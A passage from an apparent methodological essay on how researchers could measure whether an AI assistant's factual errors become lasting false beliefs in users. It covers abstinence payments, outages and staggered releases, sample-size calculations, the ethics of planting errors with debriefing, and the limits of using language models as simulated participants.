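Two weeks of abstaining is too short, though. In the stock-and-flow model, a long-term user holds about 20 false beliefs. If those beliefs have a half-life of 90 days, the user would lose only about two of them in two weeks, compared with about 15 in six months. But Zhao and colleagues paid people $40 a week to abstain, and at that rate six months would cost $1,040 per person. People would also need to avoid the AI summaries in search results, which is hard to do.

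The opposite approach is to pay people who seldom use an assistant to use it more. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) used paid quizzes to encourage people to follow particular creators, and held back $5 of each quiz payment until the person completed the next survey. The same method could encourage people to ask an assistant about set subjects, though a quiz that shows which answers are right would also correct the assistant's errors.

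Uneven drop-out could bias either version. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, 86% of the 14-day group finished, compared with 74% of the one-day group, perhaps because the 14-day group was due a much larger payment. If the people who left were less careful than those who stayed, the groups would no longer be comparable.

### Outages and staggered releases

Researchers can also use events that change people's access to an assistant for reasons unrelated to their beliefs. They would survey a large group regularly, wait for such an event, and compare how beliefs changed among the people it affected and those it didn't. They would also check that the two groups' beliefs had been changing in similar ways before the event.

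Outages of AI assistants are too brief to be useful for measuring this drift. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) notes that a failure at the internet company Cloudflare disrupted ChatGPT in November 2025, but in the stock-and-flow model, even a full day without the assistant prevents only about 0.15 false beliefs.

A lasting change in access is more promising. On 5 February 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without accounts. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) compared households that had used Google's Gemini with households that had been using ChatGPT without an account. ChatGPT use rose. Conventional searches didn't detectably change overall, but they fell by 36% among households that had previously searched less. Because users didn't choose the date, this is better evidence than a comparison of people who took up ChatGPT with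 people who hadn't yet. But browsing records can't show what anyone believed, so to measure beliefs, researchers would have needed a survey already under way.

Companies could create better evidence by randomising who receives a release. Before launching AI answers in its search tool, The Washington Post showed them to 10,922 of 37,561 readers, according to *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026). Readers in both groups searched the same articles. The newspaper assigned people by browser cookie, so someone who switched devices could have seen both versions. A company releasing a new model could instead assign people by user account, then later quiz both groups on questions that the old and new models answer differently.

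### How many people a study needs

Suppose 10% of people would give a particular wrong answer anyway, and an assistant's error raises this to 12%. The stock-and-flow model predicts a rise of about two points six months after someone reads an error, because about 8.5% of wrong claims become beliefs at first and a quarter of those remain after two half-lives.

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the study's power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The number of independent answers they need in each group is then:

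(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 3,840

If each person answers 30 questions, 128 people per group would be enough if all the answers were independent. But one person's answers tend to resemble each other, because some people are more credulous or more forgetful than others. With a correlation of 0.05 between answers from the same person, the researchers need 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45 times as many answers, or about 313 people per group. To allow for 30% dropping out, they should recruit about 450 per group.

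A 30% dropout rate may be too optimistic for a long study. Zhao and colleagues lost 20% of participants in two weeks, and Henderson and colleagues got complete, usable data from 507 of 608 people in their month-long experiment. In *Living with AI Companions*, 63% of participants didn't return after about a year. At that rate, researchers would have to recruit about 840 people per group.

The calculation so far assumes that everyone in one group read each error and nobody in the other did. When researchers can't control what people ask, most participants will never come across a given error. If only 5% do, the two-point rise among them becomes an average rise of 0.1 points across the group. The effect is 20 times smaller, and because the sample grows with the square of that number, the study needs about 400 times as many people. (The exact figure in this example is about 370, because answers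 vary slightly less when the second percentage is lower.)

| Share of people who met each error | Average rise | Answers per group | People per group | Recruits per group, with 30% drop-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 points | 3,840 | 313 | 450 |
| 50% | 1 point | 14,700 | 1,200 | 1,720 |
| 20% | 0.4 points | 89,900 | 7,340 | 10,500 |
| 5% | 0.1 points | 1,420,000 | 116,000 | 166,000 |

A study with 450 people per group that tested them on errors only 5% of them had encountered would almost certainly find no effect even if the errors had one, so a null result would not be evidence against drift.

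People who don't follow a study's plan shrink the measured effect further. *Beyond Code* (2025), a study of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, warns that people who evaded the ban with VPNs, which disguise a user's location, would make its effect look smaller than it was. If only half of a group changes its behaviour, the required sample grows fourfold again.

Two changes would sharply reduce the sample size needed. The first is to compare each person's answers about errors they saw with their answers about facts they didn't, so that differences between people cancel out. With 30 answers of each kind per person, about 120 people in total would be enough before allowing for drop-out, provided that errors affect everyone about equally. Both the seeded-error study and the log study allow this comparison. The second is to use open questions, because few people would answer them with the specific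 error by chance. If the starting rate were 3%, as in the experiment by James and Storm, detecting a rise to 5% would take about 1,500 answers per group instead of 3,840.

Researchers need to include enough facts as well as enough people, because both vary. A result based on five memorable errors might not apply to other errors, however many people took part.

### The ethics of planting errors

In a seeded-error study, researchers deliberately mislead participants, and to measure drift they have to leave them misled for months. They should therefore avoid medicine, money, law, voting and anything else people might act on. Bell and colleagues used invented brands, so their claims couldn't affect what anyone bought. But a study that used only invented facts would probably overestimate how long errors last, because participants would never come across a correction, as they might with the date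 of a real museum.

Researchers should tell participants at the start that some of the assistant's answers will be wrong. General warnings do little to stop people from accepting errors, so this one might not spoil the experiment. Researchers can withhold the details until the end. In *Althea* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, the researchers at first didn't tell participants what specifically interested them, explained it after each of two sessions about ten days apart, and let people have their data removed.

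A debriefing must name each false claim and correct it, because a general statement that some information was false is usually not enough. Greene and Murphy cite a review that found that fewer than a quarter of recent misinformation papers reported a specific debriefing. They also describe a study that followed people for six months after a debriefing and found them less likely than newcomers to report a false memory of a story they had seen. But in Greene and Murphy's own experiment, some people still believed the most plausible story after the debriefing, so researchers should test again afterward and repeat any correction that failed.

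Researchers could randomly assign participants to take a single follow-up test after one, three or six months, and debrief each group straight afterwards. If the same people took all three tests, debriefing would have to wait until the last one, because correcting them sooner would end the experiment for them. With separate groups, most people would stay misled for less time, and an earlier follow-up couldn't affect anyone's later answers. The study would need more participants, since each would be followed up only once.

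If a participant has repeated an error to other people, researchers can't debrief those people. They could ask participants to pass on the corrections, but many participants won't remember whom they told.

Researchers who study conversation logs don't have to plant errors, but the logs can contain medical details and the names of people who never agreed to take part. If the researchers find that an assistant gave someone a wrong dose, they have to tell that person at once. This would probably cut the error short, so the study would provide little evidence about how long the most dangerous errors last.

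### Simulated participants

Researchers could avoid misleading anyone by having language models play the participants. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* tested whether models respond to repetition as people do. Four models each played a social media user who looked through five short feeds and then rated four statements, one that had appeared in every feed and three that were new.

Each of the four models showed a different pattern across the 336,000 ratings. Gemma-3-4b-it came closest to the human effect on judgements of truth. Qwen2.5-7B rated repeated statements higher in general, including for importance and interest. GPT-5-nano showed no effect on truth, while Llama-3.1-8B rated repeated statements as slightly truer but lower on other qualities. A researcher who had tested only one of these models could have concluded that repetition strengthens belief or that it has no effect, depending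 on the model.

Simulated people can also fail to keep up with changes in real people. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) compared simulated survey answers with real ones. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of real respondents using short-form media rose from 69.6% to 86.5%. When the researchers generated new answers for 2025, the simulated share was about 69 percentage points too low with one model and about 55 points too low with the other.

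Drift would be even harder to simulate, because it depends on how people forget. In the repetition experiment, everything a model had read was still in its context when it gave its ratings, so there was no equivalent of six months of ordinary life in which a person would forget some of it. Researchers could instruct a model to forget at a certain rate, but then they would be choosing the number they wanted to measure. Larger models might imitate people better than these four, but researchers would need results from human participants to find out which ones do.
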